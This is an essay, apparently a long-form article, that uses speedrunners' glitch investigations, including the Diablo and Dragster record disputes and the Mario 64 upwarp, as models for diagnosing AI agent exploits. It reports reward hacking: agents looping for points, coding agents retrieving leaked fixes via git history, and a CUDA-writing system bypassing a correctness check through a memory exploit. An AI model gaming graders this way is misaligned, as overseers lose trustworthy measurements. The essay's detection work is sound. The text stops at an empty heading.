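# What speedrunners' reverse engineering of game glitches teaches about diagnosing agent exploits

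## Glitches, agents and unexplained high scores

Speedrunners try to finish a video game, or a defined part of one, as fast as possible under an agreed set of rules. They have studied some games for decades, finding hundreds of glitches and working out what causes many of them. AI systems in training sometimes score far higher than anyone expected by using a method nobody designed, and occasionally nobody can tell what the method is. Speedrunners' methods for tracing a strange result to its cause may help in these cases, if the two situations are similar enough.

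### Speedruns and glitches

The players of each game write the rules for its speedruns, and many games have several sets of rules, called "categories". *Automating Speedrun Routing* (Groß, Zühlke and Naujoks, 2021) describes the common ones. In an "any%" run, the player may reach the ending by almost any means, with any percentage of the game completed. A "100%" run must meet every objective, and a "glitchless" run cannot use glitches. Runners post video of their runs as proof. *We Call This Controller Skip* (Cook, Charity and colleagues, 2025) reports that speedrun.com, the most popular site for speedruns, has over 5.4 million runs.

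A glitch is game behaviour that the makers did not intend and that a player can trigger. Players disagree about which behaviours count. For example, the hero of *The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* moves faster backwards than forwards. Groß and colleagues treat walking backwards as a clever use of the intended game, but they count walking through a wall as a glitch.

The wall jump in *Super Mario Bros.* clearly shows the difference between a glitch's root cause and its visible effect. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (Forward, Limmer and colleagues, 2024), which classifies 237 glitches in four Mario games, traces the jump to the order of the program's operations. On every frame (the game draws about sixty a second), the program first moves Mario at his current speed without checking for obstacles, then pushes him out of any wall he has entered. The test for whether he may jump looks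 for a block directly beneath him. If his foot has sunk slightly into a wall when that test runs, a brick in the wall counts as a floor, and the player can jump off it. The order of operations is the root cause, meaning the fault without which the behaviour would not occur, and the leap off the wall is its visible effect.

Much of this knowledge comes from emulators, programs that imitate a console and let the user pause it, step through it one frame at a time and read its memory. An emulator can also store a save state, a complete copy of the console's condition at one moment, from which play can restart. People use these tools to make tool-assisted speedruns (TAS). The person making a TAS advances the game by a frame, tries a button, looks at the result, goes back to the save state if another button might do better, and keeps the best choice. This produces a file of button presses for every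 frame, which a machine plays back. If the emulator is deterministic, the same presses from the same starting point give the same run, so anybody with the file can replay and inspect it. Cook and colleagues stress that people build these runs by hand, without AI search.

A TAS also marks the limit for human players. A TAS from 2019 finished *Super Mario Bros.* in 4 minutes 54.265 seconds, and players believe that no run within the rules can be faster. *Super Mario Speedrunner In Full Cosplay Comes 2 Frames Shy* (Velasco, 2026) reports that the speedrunner Niftski came within two frames of that time during a livestream on 31 October 2026. An older TAS is faster, but it presses left and right at the same time, which a standard controller cannot do and the rules forbid.

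The most powerful glitches give arbitrary code execution (ACE), which means that they make the game run instructions chosen by the player.

### Agents and rewards

In AI research, an agent is a system that takes actions in an environment, such as a game, a simulator or an ordinary computer system, to achieve a goal or earn reward. The reward is a number that training is meant to raise. After the agent acts, a grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, scores the result. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to a high score become more likely. After many rounds, the agent has a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and loses reward for breaking it.

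Many current agents write software, and they learn in the same way. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual arrangement. The agent receives a description of a bug and a copy of the code repository from before its developers fixed that bug. The reward comes from hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. The transcript is the record of the agent's actions, its tools' outputs and any written reasoning.

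The designer's intention affects this loop only through the reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy optimises the implemented reward, whatever the designer imagined. A difference between the two can allow an agent exploit, a way of getting a high score that the designers did not intend. Researchers also call this reward hacking.

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which concerns the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the racing, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

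The trained agent could score highly without finishing the course. It found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, and higher than anyone can by completing the course in the normal way.

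This exploit was easy to explain, because anyone who knew the scoring rule and watched the boat for a minute could say where the points came from. It was also fairly easy to guess what would have prevented it. Dharna and colleagues doubt that the agent would have learned to circle forever on a course with the targets elsewhere or with no lagoon.

Watching an agent does not always explain its score. An unexplained high-reward behaviour is one that scores high repeatably, though nobody can say why. *Back to Basics* (2018) gives a small example from the Atari game *Q\*bert*. It trained agents with an evolution strategy, a method that tries random variations of a neural network and builds on the ones that score best. After something one agent did, the game failed to advance to its second round, which the paper says happened "for a reason unknown to us". The platforms began to blink, and the agent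 collected close to a million points before time ran out. The same network scored low in 22 of 30 evaluation runs, which differed in their starting conditions.

The researchers could watch the behaviour and knew that it depended somehow on how the game began. But they had not found its root cause or a minimal reproduction, which is the shortest set of conditions and inputs that still produces the behaviour.

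### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

*AI Finds A Way*, which appeared in August 2026, collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are new, first-hand accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from publications and interviews. The authors chose the stories for being surprising, so the collection is good evidence of what can happen but not of how often it does.

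Dharna and colleagues sort the exploits by where the flaw lies. In some cases, the agent plays by the rules of the environment, but the reward favors the wrong behavior. In others, the reward may be reasonable, but the agent uses a bug or a missing constraint in the environment to bypass the challenge. Fixing a flawed reward usually means changing what earns points, while fixing a flawed environment usually means repairing a bug or adding an explicit rule.

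One set of battle exercises in the strategy game *StarCraft II* exposed flaws in both the reward and the environment. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, some of which have shields that regenerate. The agents exploited this reward by repeatedly letting the shields recover and damaging them again when they could have finished the enemy off. In other experiments on the same exercises, the reward climbed steadily, and the researchers thought training was going as planned until they looked at what the agents did. The agents were exploiting a flaw in the environment by running out of the area in which the training software controlled them. Outside it, the game's built-in AI, which is fairly competent, took over the fighting.

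Dharna and colleagues caution that the boundary between their categories is "necessarily fuzzy", because reward and environment define the task together. In the second *StarCraft* case, for example, the researchers changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. If the researchers had instead subtracted points whenever it took over, Dharna and colleagues say they would have filed the same behaviour under flawed rewards. They класs *CoastRunners* as a reward flaw, but the exploit also depended on features of the environment, namely a lagoon and targets that came back.

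Environment flaws are a current problem in coding work. *Maco-RL* (2026), which presents a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models earned reward by copying solutions left in the environment. On one task, a model used a standard command, `git show`, to retrieve the finished fix from the project's recorded history. On another, it copied working code from a build folder. The developers were able to remove the history and the leftover copies because they could see in the recorded actions where the models had found the solutions.

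*AI Finds A Way* includes a case that the researchers never fully explained. In a method called PAIRED, an "adversary" program sets tasks for two agents and earns reward for the gap between their scores, which is supposed to yield tasks of useful difficulty. When researchers tried it on a simulated robot, with the adversary altering the resistance of a joint, the adversary seemed to set much lower resistance for one agent than for the other. This would widen the gap and increase its reward, but it was unclear how the adversary told the two agents apart. The agents may have begun to move through different states, which would have let the adversary identify each agent from its state alone.

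### How alike the two situations are

A speedrunner and an agent both try to improve a score by using permitted inputs on software they did not write. Speedrun.com bans any manipulation of the hardware, so a runner has to find glitches using the buttons that every player has. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (Backus, 2025) records a similar defence of players who exploit bugs in competitive gaming, that they explored what the game offered and did not alter it. A coding agent that types `git show` is likewise using a command that the environment makes available.

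An agent's results can also look very similar to a glitch hunter's. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that an exploring agent found a previously undocumented bug in *Montezuma's Revenge*, another old Atari game. If the player is carrying a key, jumps left from a rope in a certain room and touches the platform where a skull rolls, the game uses up the key and gives a reward. A key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick indefinitely. The paper sets out the sequence frame by frame, much as a glitch hunter might.

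The main weakness of the comparison is that speedrunners look for glitches knowingly and explain them to each other, while a trained agent may do neither, leaving an investigator with nobody to ask. Even when speedrunners find a glitch by accident, as Cook and colleagues say often happens, somebody then tries to reproduce it and tell others how. Dharna and colleagues describe agents in the dungeon game *NetHack* that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points, when the real aim was to retrieve an amulet from the bottom. They write that these agents did not know the behaviour was undesirable.

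Agents built on language models complicate this, since they can read code and write down their reasoning. Even so, their ability to use a fault may not match their understanding of it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models in games with planted loopholes. Reading a hidden solution file reliably raised their win rates. Bugs in the game's logic helped in some games and much less in others, and the paper suggests that models sometimes did not clearly see how to use the bug to win.

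Speedrunners and agents also differ, to a lesser extent, in what they can do, because researchers often restrict an agent's actions. Cook and colleagues point out that programs in one Mario AI competition made only 25 decisions a second, too few for tricks that depend on a single frame of the original game.

Others have noticed this likeness before. Gwern's *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, which Karlsson's *How to walk through walls* dates to 2012, groups speedrunning with hacking, burglary and stage magic. In each, someone looks past what a system presents to the parts it is made of. In a game, that means looking past walls and levels to bits and memory locations. Gwern also suggests that blind search, including evolutionary AI, works without the map people use, so it can't be misled by that map and comes across whatever is really there. That would explain how an agent reaches a speedrunner's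 result without any of the speedrunner's insight.

On the forum LessWrong, Jay Bailey recommended speedrun glitches for building intuition about strong optimisation, and about the difference between software that works in normal use and software that holds up when someone deliberately tries to break it. One reader objected that the glitches depend on knowledge from outside the game, which an agent inside it would lack. Another replied that learning agents are famous for finding exploits from inside the game. The *Montezuma's Revenge* bug supports the reply. The objection also matters less for diagnosing an exploit than for discovering one, because the person investigating an agent is outside the game.

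*Speedrun ruiner research idea*, also on LessWrong, makes the most concrete proposal. It describes a tool that would watch the memory of any game, detect glitchy behaviour and block it. The post argues that anything that ruins speedruns in general would also protect the training of agents short of superintelligence. The tool would gain points for each glitch it blocked and lose points for blocking play that was just very clever. The author reports posting the idea twenty minutes after having it. The post gives an 80 percent chance that the idea is worth pursuing, a 25 percent chance that someone could build such a tool, and a 50 percent chance that the methods would transfer well to AI training.

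One commenter thought it would be nearly impossible to build a tool that works for all games. The author answered that the tool could locate where a game stores the player's position and watch for sudden jumps. An investigator would then know when something odd had happened, but not what caused it. Another commenter argued that if training on human judgements can teach a model the blurry line between playing well and breaking the game, developers can train the agent that way directly, and the detector only saves effort. If it cannot, the commenter said, the detector will not work. The author conceded that this might be right and settled for calling the tool one more low-effort trick to add to the others.

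## Check that the score is real

A surprisingly high score has three possible explanations. The record may be false, and the run never took place as shown. The run may have taken place, but the timer or grader gave it the wrong score. Or the behaviour may be real and the score correct under the rules as programmed, as with the *Q\*bert* agent that scored nearly a million points. It makes sense to settle which explanation applies before looking for a glitch, because there may be no glitch to find if the video was edited.

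A false record often contradicts itself or the game it supposedly came from, because an editor has joined details that could not occur together. Measuring the same run by a different method can expose a faulty timer or grader. If the behaviour is real, playing back the same inputs should give the same result, and an independent measurement should agree with the first.

With agents, the last two explanations can both be true. If an agent writes code that stops the grader from checking its answer, the score is wrong, but the agent really did interfere with the grader. An investigator who finds a faulty measurement therefore still has to check whether the agent caused the fault. Researchers who keep the agent's files themselves have less reason than speedrun referees to suspect a false record, although an agent that can edit its own log could falsify a transcript.

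### The Diablo record

In January 2009 Maciej Maselewski, known as Groobo, submitted a run of the role-playing game *Diablo* that lasted 3 minutes 12 seconds. It was a "segmented" run, in which the player may save the game, replay a section until it goes well and join the best attempts, and it had 27 segments. The website Speed Demos Archive checked and published it, and few people tried to beat it.

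Cecil and Brown's *Analysis of Groobo's Diablo WR Speedrun* describes how the run was discredited fifteen years later. Allan Cecil and other enthusiasts were planning a tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) of *Diablo* and used Groobo's route as a starting point. They noticed that he had been extremely lucky, with the stairs down at most seven tiles from the entrance on each of the first nine dungeon levels.

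*Diablo* randomly generates the layouts of its 16 dungeon levels from a single number. When a player starts a new game, the program uses the date and time, to the second, as a seed, the starting value for a random number generator. The generator produces 16 more seeds, one per level, and the program stores them in the save file. A given level seed always produces the same layout, so a player can't get a better dungeon by reloading. The program accepts only dates from 1970 to 2038, which allows 2,177,452,800 different games, one for each second.

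A computer can generate all of them. The team used a reconstruction of the game's source code to search every seed over several weeks, including seeds outside the valid dates. No game contained the sequence of stairs in the video. The team then looked for the levels one at a time by copying the pattern of tiles from the video into a level editor and searching for a match. They identified 13 of the 16 exactly, all from games started between 22 and 24 December 2008. Only two levels, the seventh and eighth, came from the same game, so the video combined at least 13 playthroughs. On the ninth level, the monsters stood in positions that occur only in games dated 2056 or 2074, which nobody can start without modifying the program.

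Some of the other evidence needed no search. The title screen is from version 1.09 of the game, the main menu is from version 1.00, and a glitch near the end works only in versions before 1.07. A ring that the character picks up is missing from the inventory a few seconds later, then reappears.

The last fight shows how a run can pass one test and fail a stricter one. The team estimated the character's level from how much magic each spell used, and calculated that a fireball could do at most 45.5 points of damage. The final enemy has 833 points of health, so killing it takes at least 19 fireballs. Groobo used exactly 19, which was just possible if every fireball hit and did maximum damage. The team then recreated the fight from the same level seed. The monsters behaved as they do in the video for 1.5 seconds, then made different decisions. The recreation matched the video throughout only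 when the team raised the fireball's damage to that of a character 14 levels higher.

In August 2024, after a WIRED journalist reached him, Groobo denied breaking the archive's rules. "My run is a segmented/spliced run. It always has been," he wrote, adding that he had never passed it off as anything else or entered it in a competition. He said he had used a character editor, but only for research and not in the recorded segments. His reply would account for the joins in the video but not for monsters from 2074, and a segmented run is still supposed to be one game. Cecil and Brown accept that he may have had no malicious intent. Speed Demos Archive removed all his *Diablo* runs in September 2024 and offered to reconsider if he could provide something concrete. Guinness World Records' *Fastest completion of an RPG videogame* still lists the time but marks the record inactive.

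Groobo's time of 3:12 was possible. Members of the team later made a TAS that takes 1 minute 46 seconds by the archive's timing method. *Submission #9396*, by staphen, AJenbo and colleagues, explains that the TAS controls the game's luck legitimately, by splitting piles of gold to move the random number generator on to its next number. Checking only whether 3:12 was possible would therefore not have exposed Groobo's run.

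### The Dragster record

In the second case, there was almost nothing to examine except the claimed time. *Dragster* (1980) is a drag-racing game for the Atari 2600 console in which the player controls little more than the gas and the clutch. Todd Rogers claimed a time of 5.51 seconds in 1982. Thirty-five years later, the best time with video evidence was 5.61, according to the games site Kotaku. The game's timer moves in steps of about 0.03 seconds, so Rogers's claimed time was three steps faster.

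The speedrunner Eric Koziel assumed that Rogers had found some obscure bug. To look for it, Koziel disassembled the game, translating its machine code back into readable instructions. He published the result on TASVideos, a site for tool-assisted runs. He found no bug, but he worked out the exact rules for how the car moves and put them into a spreadsheet.

Thirty times a second, the game calculates a speed limit from the tachometer, which shows how fast the engine is turning. In first gear the limit equals the tachometer reading, and it roughly doubles with each higher gear. The car's speed rises by 2 if it is below the limit and falls by 1 if it is above. The game then adds the speed to the distance covered, and the race ends at 24,832 units. The best run Koziel could construct took 5.57 seconds and crossed the line with 98 units to spare. To finish one timer step sooner, it would have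 needed about 158 more units.

Rogers told Kotaku that there were "like nine ways to shift" and that Koziel had considered only one pattern. Rogers had written in a 2002 forum post that he revved the engine during the countdown and was already in second gear when it reached zero. David Crane, who designed the game, defended him. Crane said that Activision, its publisher, had required a photograph of the screen, and he argued that people should ask why the analysis disagreed with the evidence.

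A player called MrWint then checked Koziel's work, worried that the spreadsheet might leave out something a player could do. MrWint disassembled the game again from scratch, which meant reading only about 800 instructions, and reported on TASVideos that Koziel had missed a detail about the tachometer. The game does not reset it between races, so a player can start from readings that the spreadsheet ruled out. MrWint searched those starts too, and the best time was still 5.57.

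The blog post *What happens if a modern constraint satisfaction and optimization program...* describes a more complete search using a constraint solver, a program that either finds a solution meeting every condition or proves that none exists. Given the game's rules, the solver covered every combination of gas, clutch and starting condition, including the nine ways to shift, and proved in about seven minutes that no time under 5.57 was possible. When the rules were changed so that the car started in second gear, 5.51 became possible. Rogers claimed that time and said he had started in second gear, but the game's code disqualifies a player who shifts into even first gear before the countdown ends.

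Jentzsch (2017), an Atari programmer, instead made the problem easier. He built a version of the model in which the engine is always at full revs and the car loses acceleration only for an instant at each shift. The best time in this version is at least as good as the best time in the real game. Koziel wrote in the same discussion that even an idealised *Dragster* of this sort could not produce 5.51. Mathematicians call this method a relaxation. If a target is out of reach after some constraints are dropped, it is also out of reach with all of them in place. A former referee who posts as fbx describes applying the same idea to Rogers's record in *Barnstorming*, a game in which a pilot loses speed by steering around obstacles. By fbx's account, in a comment on the engineering site element14, he removed all the obstacles, flew straight to the finish and was still half a second slower than the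 record.

One of Rogers's supporters answered that Activision's own simulation had given 5.54 as the limit, and that Rogers had already proved it wrong by beating it. Jentzsch had already complained, in the post that opened the discussion, that if any analysis may be flawed in some unspecified way, no analysis can ever disprove a record. He thought it sensible to agree on the assumptions at the start.

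The calculation still assumed that the console worked properly. Koziel told Kotaku that a memory fault in Rogers's Atari might have produced a 5.51. The calculation shows that nobody could get that time in normal play, but not whether Rogers made it up or saw it on a broken machine.

Twin Galaxies, the organisation that keeps the leaderboard, removed all of Rogers's scores in 2018. In a statement quoted by Stevivor, it said it could not find the evidence Activision had used or anyone willing to testify to seeing it. Guinness removed his records as well. Kotaku's *Guinness Officially Nixes Todd Rogers' Dragster Records* reports that Rogers told his followers he applauded the strong stance on cheating but disagreed with the decision in his own case, and maintained that he had achieved the time in front of Activision's staff. Crane remembered watching him play, but not what he scored.

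### Playing a run back on the original console

Both investigations relied on emulators, which are software copies of old machines. An emulator that handles some rare case differently from the real console may allow a glitch that the console does not. The usual test for this is console verification, in which a device connected in place of the controller plays back the button presses from a TAS on the real console. If the game reaches the same ending, the run does not depend on an emulator error.

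The inputs usually need converting first. According to the TASVideos guide to console verification, most emulators store one set of button presses per frame, but most consoles don't read their controllers that regularly. The replay device also has to stay synchronized with the game, usually by counting each time the console checks the controller. On some machines it has to count clock cycles or monitor the video signal.

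A successful playback is therefore much more informative than a failed one, since a failure on the console may come from an inaccurate emulator or from a problem with the conversion or timing. Failures are still worth recording, and Alyosha's *Console De-Verified* collects them because they tend to expose hardware quirks that standard emulator tests miss.

Cecil played back one car's half of Koziel's *Dragster* run on a real Atari, but his equipment could not handle both cars, so he did not mark the run as fully verified. MrWint argued that the incomplete verification hardly mattered for this game. *Dragster* updates its own timer once per pass through its main loop, so an emulator that executes the instructions in the right order gets the right time, even if it runs them too fast or too slowly.

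For an agent, the nearest equivalent is to run its output on a clean machine with a separately written grader. This is easy when the output is a program. It is harder when the agent's actions only have meaning in the simulator it was trained in, because replaying them there would reproduce any simulator bug along with the score.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write CUDA kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips. Faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run. The system translated ordinary code in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, into kernels and then improved them by an evolutionary method. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the original claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times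 faster than plain PyTorch.

Sakana had published an archive of the kernels, and some people ran them and could not confirm the speedups. Within days the company issued a statement, which the notes page *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces. In it, Sakana thanked readers "like @main_horse", a user of the social network X, for testing the kernels and discovering that the system had found a way to cheat. According to the statement, the system had used "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" to avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

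*KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the kernel-writing tasks that Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab maintains, explains how a memory exploit can work. The grader runs a trusted version of the calculation and the agent's kernel, then compares their answers. If it reads both answers from the same region of memory, a kernel that does nothing can run very fast and be marked correct, because the trusted version's answer is still there.

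In Sakana's case, therefore, the agent's own output caused a wrong measurement. The files were real, and the evaluation code did award the scores. People outside the company found the fault by running the same kernels under different conditions, as a replay device does for a TAS.

Sakana then rebuilt its evaluation. The page for the revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, presents a new benchmark that tests kernels in more varied conditions, and a system that uses language models meant to screen out incorrect kernels before the hardware tests. On that page, Sakana still claims that the kernels beat PyTorch in practical applications, but gives no figure to replace the original speedup of 10 to 100 times, so the size of the remaining gain is unclear.

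Kernel timings can also be wrong without any exploit. The Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that finished in a few microseconds, where launching the kernel could take much longer than the calculation itself. Good and poor kernels then had similar timings. The lab enlarged the tasks so that each would take between 1 and 15 milliseconds.

### Calculating the highest possible score

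The strongest check in these cases was to work out which scores the system allowed. This doesn't require explaining how the player or agent got the score, or depend on the record being accurate. The *Dragster* analysis worked even though nobody could produce a photograph or a video.

For kernels, the limit is easy to calculate. The Scaling Intelligence Lab gives the example of multiplying two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns, on Nvidia's H100 chip. The standard method needs about 2 × 4,096³ operations, or 137 billion. The chip can do at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. The chip also has to move about 96 megabytes of data, which takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two jobs can overlap, so the larger number is the limit. If a kernel's reported time is below 0.138 milliseconds, something is wrong. The lab adds that real kernels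 rarely get close to the limit, so even a time very near it is a reason to look further.

The limit holds only if its assumptions do, and one of these is that the kernel has to do the work. The evaluation group METR removed 43 tasks when it re-examined KernelBench, some because the answer was a constant. One such calculation turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1 and then averages them. The average depends only on how many numbers there are, so a kernel that skips the arithmetic and returns the constant would be correct and faster than the supposed limit.

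It also matters whether the limit covers glitches. Koziel and the solver worked from everything the *Dragster* program accepts, so their limit does. A limit on intended play is usually easier to calculate, but breaking it shows only that something unintended happened, not whether it happened in the grader or in the game. OpenAI's boat in *CoastRunners* beat such a limit, and its score was real.

A score below the limit is little evidence that the result is real, as Groobo's run shows. Similarly, a kernel's threefold speedup can come from cheating even when a tenfold speedup is possible.

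Many agent tasks have no useful maximum score. The highest score on a set of software tests is a pass on every test, which an honest agent can get. When a person or another model grades an essay, nobody knows how to calculate the best score an essay could deserve. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that evaluations of agents are especially hard to protect from manipulation because agents often have flexible tools, such as the ability to run code.

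An investigator may still be able to work out a minimum time for part of the task. If the honest method requires a simulation that takes an hour, and the agent submits the right result after five minutes, the agent got the result some other way. Where even this is impossible, the investigator can only grade the work a second time and read it. The Scaling Intelligence Lab strongly recommends inspecting any high-scoring output by hand, even after it passes every automated check, because new exploits keep appearing as the lab fixes the old ones.

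| Check | What it can rule out | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Compare details within the record | Careless splices and edits | Close viewing by someone who knows the game or environment |
| Search every possible starting condition | A start that the program could not have produced | Reconstructed code and, for *Diablo*, several weeks of searching |
| Play the inputs back on the original system | An emulator error | A replay device, converted inputs and precise timing |
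| Run the saved output under a separate grader | A fault in the first grader, unless the second shares it | Little for a kernel, much more for work that needs human judgement |
| Calculate the highest possible score | Any score above the limit, if the assumptions hold | A few lines of arithmetic for a kernel, a full disassembly for *Dragster* |
| Calculate a limit for an easier version of the task | Any score that is out of reach even then | Less analysis, but more false scores get through |

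## Reproduce the behaviour

Once investigators trust a score, their next job is to reproduce the behaviour. Reproducing it on demand lets them change one thing at a time and see when it stops. If they never manage to reproduce it, they can study only the record of the original run, which for one famous *Super Mario 64* glitch is a short, blurry video.

### Why a tool-assisted run repeats

A list of button presses is enough to reproduce a whole run, from power-on to the ending. A console's state is everything in its memory and processor. On each frame, the program reads the controller and calculates the next state from the current state and the buttons. Two runs that start in the same state and receive the same buttons on every frame will therefore go through the same states to the end.

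Repeating a run exactly requires a fixed starting state, the full list of inputs, and a deterministic emulator. Randomness in the game is usually no obstacle, because the game computes its random numbers from values already in memory. If a value comes from outside the game, as the date and time did in *Diablo*, the input file has to fix that value too.

Even the reset button can be an input. In *Pokémon Plays Twitch*, Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter describe corrupting a saved game in *Pokémon Red* by resetting the console within a window of about 20 milliseconds while it was writing the save. They wired their replay device to the console so the device could also trigger the reset.

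The TASVideos guidelines say that a file should store the player's input but not the results, such as video frames or processor state, because results are easy to tamper with.

Save states let an investigator skip most of the run. If something odd happens forty minutes in, each new attempt can start from the same place, a second before the event. A state only makes sense with the inputs that led to it, so the TASVideos guidelines on re-recording call for the emulator to store those inputs in the save state. A state with 500 frames of input belongs to the current run only if those inputs match the run's first 500 frames.

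In practice, determinism takes work. Alyosha notes that some games for the Nintendo Entertainment System read memory they never set, so their behaviour can depend on whatever the chips contained at power-on. A save state can also omit something, such as a timer, so the run goes differently after loading. In the forum thread *Bsnes core*, natt explained that people used to be able to make some recorded runs play out differently in one emulator just by taking extra save states.

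### The Super Mario 64 upwarp

On 21 September 2013, the speedrunner DOTA_Teabag was racing another player through *Super Mario 64*. In the level Tick Tock Clock, Mario was about to land on a platform when he shot up past the ceiling above him and landed on a much higher platform. Players already knew of a glitch that moves Mario upwards, but according to Kill Screen, it needs a ceiling he can hang from and usually happens while he is rising. In this case, Mario was falling and there was no such ceiling.

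The clip attracted little attention for almost two years. Then it reached pannenkoek2012, a player known for trying to complete the game with as few presses of the A button as possible. A new way to gain height could have helped him do that. In August 2015 he offered $1,000 to the first person to recreate the glitch. Kotaku's *$1,000 Bounty Offered For Mario 64 Glitch* reports that entrants had to send a recording of their inputs and a save state. Anyone with those two files could have played the glitch back.

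Nobody has claimed the money. TheGamer's *How Ionizing Particle Outer Space Helped Super Mario 64 Speedrunner Save Time* reports that people matched DOTA_Teabag's inputs frame by frame in an emulator and still failed to reproduce the glitch. But nobody had recorded his inputs, so people had to infer them from a low-quality stream, and a small tilt of the Nintendo 64's analogue stick can move Mario by less than a pixel. The failures are therefore much weaker evidence than they would have been with an input file. If a faithful replay from the same starting state had failed on an accurate emulator, that one failure would have shown that something outside the game's normal operation was involved.

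The most informative experiment changed the game's memory directly. *The Biggest Myth in Speedrunning History* (LunaticJ, 2024) describes how pannenkoek2012 rebuilt Mario's movements up to the jump and then tried two changes. Moving Mario straight to the ceiling did not quite match the clip. Changing a single bit of the number that stores his height gave a jump that looked very similar but not identical.

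The game stores height as a 32-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation in base 2. The first bit gives the sign, the next eight give an exponent, and the other 23 give a fraction. The size of the number is (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 127). Hackaday's *Cosmic Ray Flips Bit Assists Mario 64 Speedrunner* (2021) gives the two stored values in hexadecimal, from which readers can work out both heights and which bit flipped.

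| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored value | C5837800 | C4837800 |
| Sign bit | 1 (negative) | 1 (negative) |
| Exponent bits | 10001011, or 139 | 10001001, or 137 |
| 1 plus the fraction | 1.027099609375 | 1.027099609375 |
| Calculation | −1.027099609375 × 2¹² | −1.027099609375 × 2¹⁰ |
| Height | −4,207 | −1,051.75 |

The changed bit lowers the exponent by 2, which divides the height by 4. Because Mario's height was negative, this moved him up by 3,155.25 units. At a positive height, the same change would have moved him down.

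A change to one bit therefore fits what people saw, but it doesn't explain why the bit changed. The popular explanation is a cosmic ray. Particles from space strike the atmosphere and produce showers of other particles, and one of these can occasionally turn a 1 into a 0 in a memory chip. TheGamer reported this in 2020 as the established cause, and many other outlets repeated it.

The person who ran the experiment was much less sure. In a note quoted by IFLScience's *Radiation From Space May Have Helped A Super Mario Speedrunner Save Time*, pannenkoek2012 called the idea "a bit far-fetched" and suggested that some part of the game might treat the height as a whole number and subtract from it. Subtracting 1 from the first byte would give the same result, since C5 minus 1 is C4. Players have since reconstructed the game's source code and found nothing in it that would do this.

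Faulty hardware is another candidate. LunaticJ reports that in 2018 DOTA_Teabag said he often had to tilt his cartridge to get the game to start. Another player bought and tested the console and cartridge but could not recreate the jump. Something similar happened to a runner called dumpdome64 in May 2020, when a moving block in the same level suddenly appeared far below its proper place. According to *Tick Tock Clock*, a page on the game wiki Ukikipedia, early analysis traced this to a single changed bit as well. The glitch then happened to dumpdome64 again, along with other strange glitches, and Ukikipedia's *List of unsolved glitches* now attributes it to the runner's hardware. The wiki still lists DOTA_Teabag's jump as unsolved.

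LunaticJ argues that a changed bit could not explain another case, in which Mario dropped about 900 units, because a changed bit always moves a value by a power of two. This is true for bits in the fraction but not in the exponent. The change in the table moves Mario 3,155.25 units, which isn't a power of two either, so LunaticJ's reasoning would also rule out the one change known to resemble the original jump.

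### The Wind Waker Barrier Skip

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker*, a magical barrier around Hyrule Castle keeps the hero, Link, away from the final part of the game. Getting through it is known as Barrier Skip. Kotaku's *Wind Waker Speedrunner Finds Glitch People Thought Was Impossible* describes about five years of attempts, a bounty of at least $800 and many fake videos. In August 2016 a runner called Girtana1 posted a video of Link on the far side that did not show how he had got there. Other players were so sceptical that Girtana1 took it down. Then another runner, LinkOscuro, got through in *The Wind Waker HD*, the remastered version, using a recently discovered way to build up enormous speed.

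The community now had proof that the trick was possible, but no reliable way to do it. Kotaku's *One Glitch Just Completely Changed Wind Waker HD Speedrunning* reports that Girtana1 got through again in April 2017, while running software that recorded the controller inputs. Other players used the recording to work out what had happened, and within about a day a runner had completed the game with the trick and beaten the existing record by nearly 30 seconds. The gap between the first proven success and a usable method was about eight months, although Forward and colleagues write that reproducing the skip took further years.

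The method shows why players had so rarely succeeded by luck. According to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Barrier Skip*, Link must first let the barrier knock him down, then take out a particular kind of item on the last frame of the flashing that follows. He must then slide into the barrier facing one of 16 directions, numbered 48304 to 48319. The game has 65,536 directions, so a player facing a random way would be right about once in 4,096 attempts. Link's speed matters much less, since anything from 40 to 6,000 units works.

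Players can't load a save state in an ordinary speedrun, so they use a "setup", a series of moves that puts the game into a known state. The slowest setup for Barrier Skip includes three backflips, four sword slashes and sixteen bottle swings, and it produces the same angle every time.

The high-speed slide doesn't exist in the original GameCube version. In 2019, Kotaku reported, players of that version got past the barrier by firing so many arrows that the game ran short of memory and removed the barrier to make room. Unrelated faults let Link reach the same place in both versions. Finding one way to produce an effect therefore doesn't prove that the original event happened that way. The same problem applies to the changed bit in *Super Mario 64*.

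### Replaying an agent's actions

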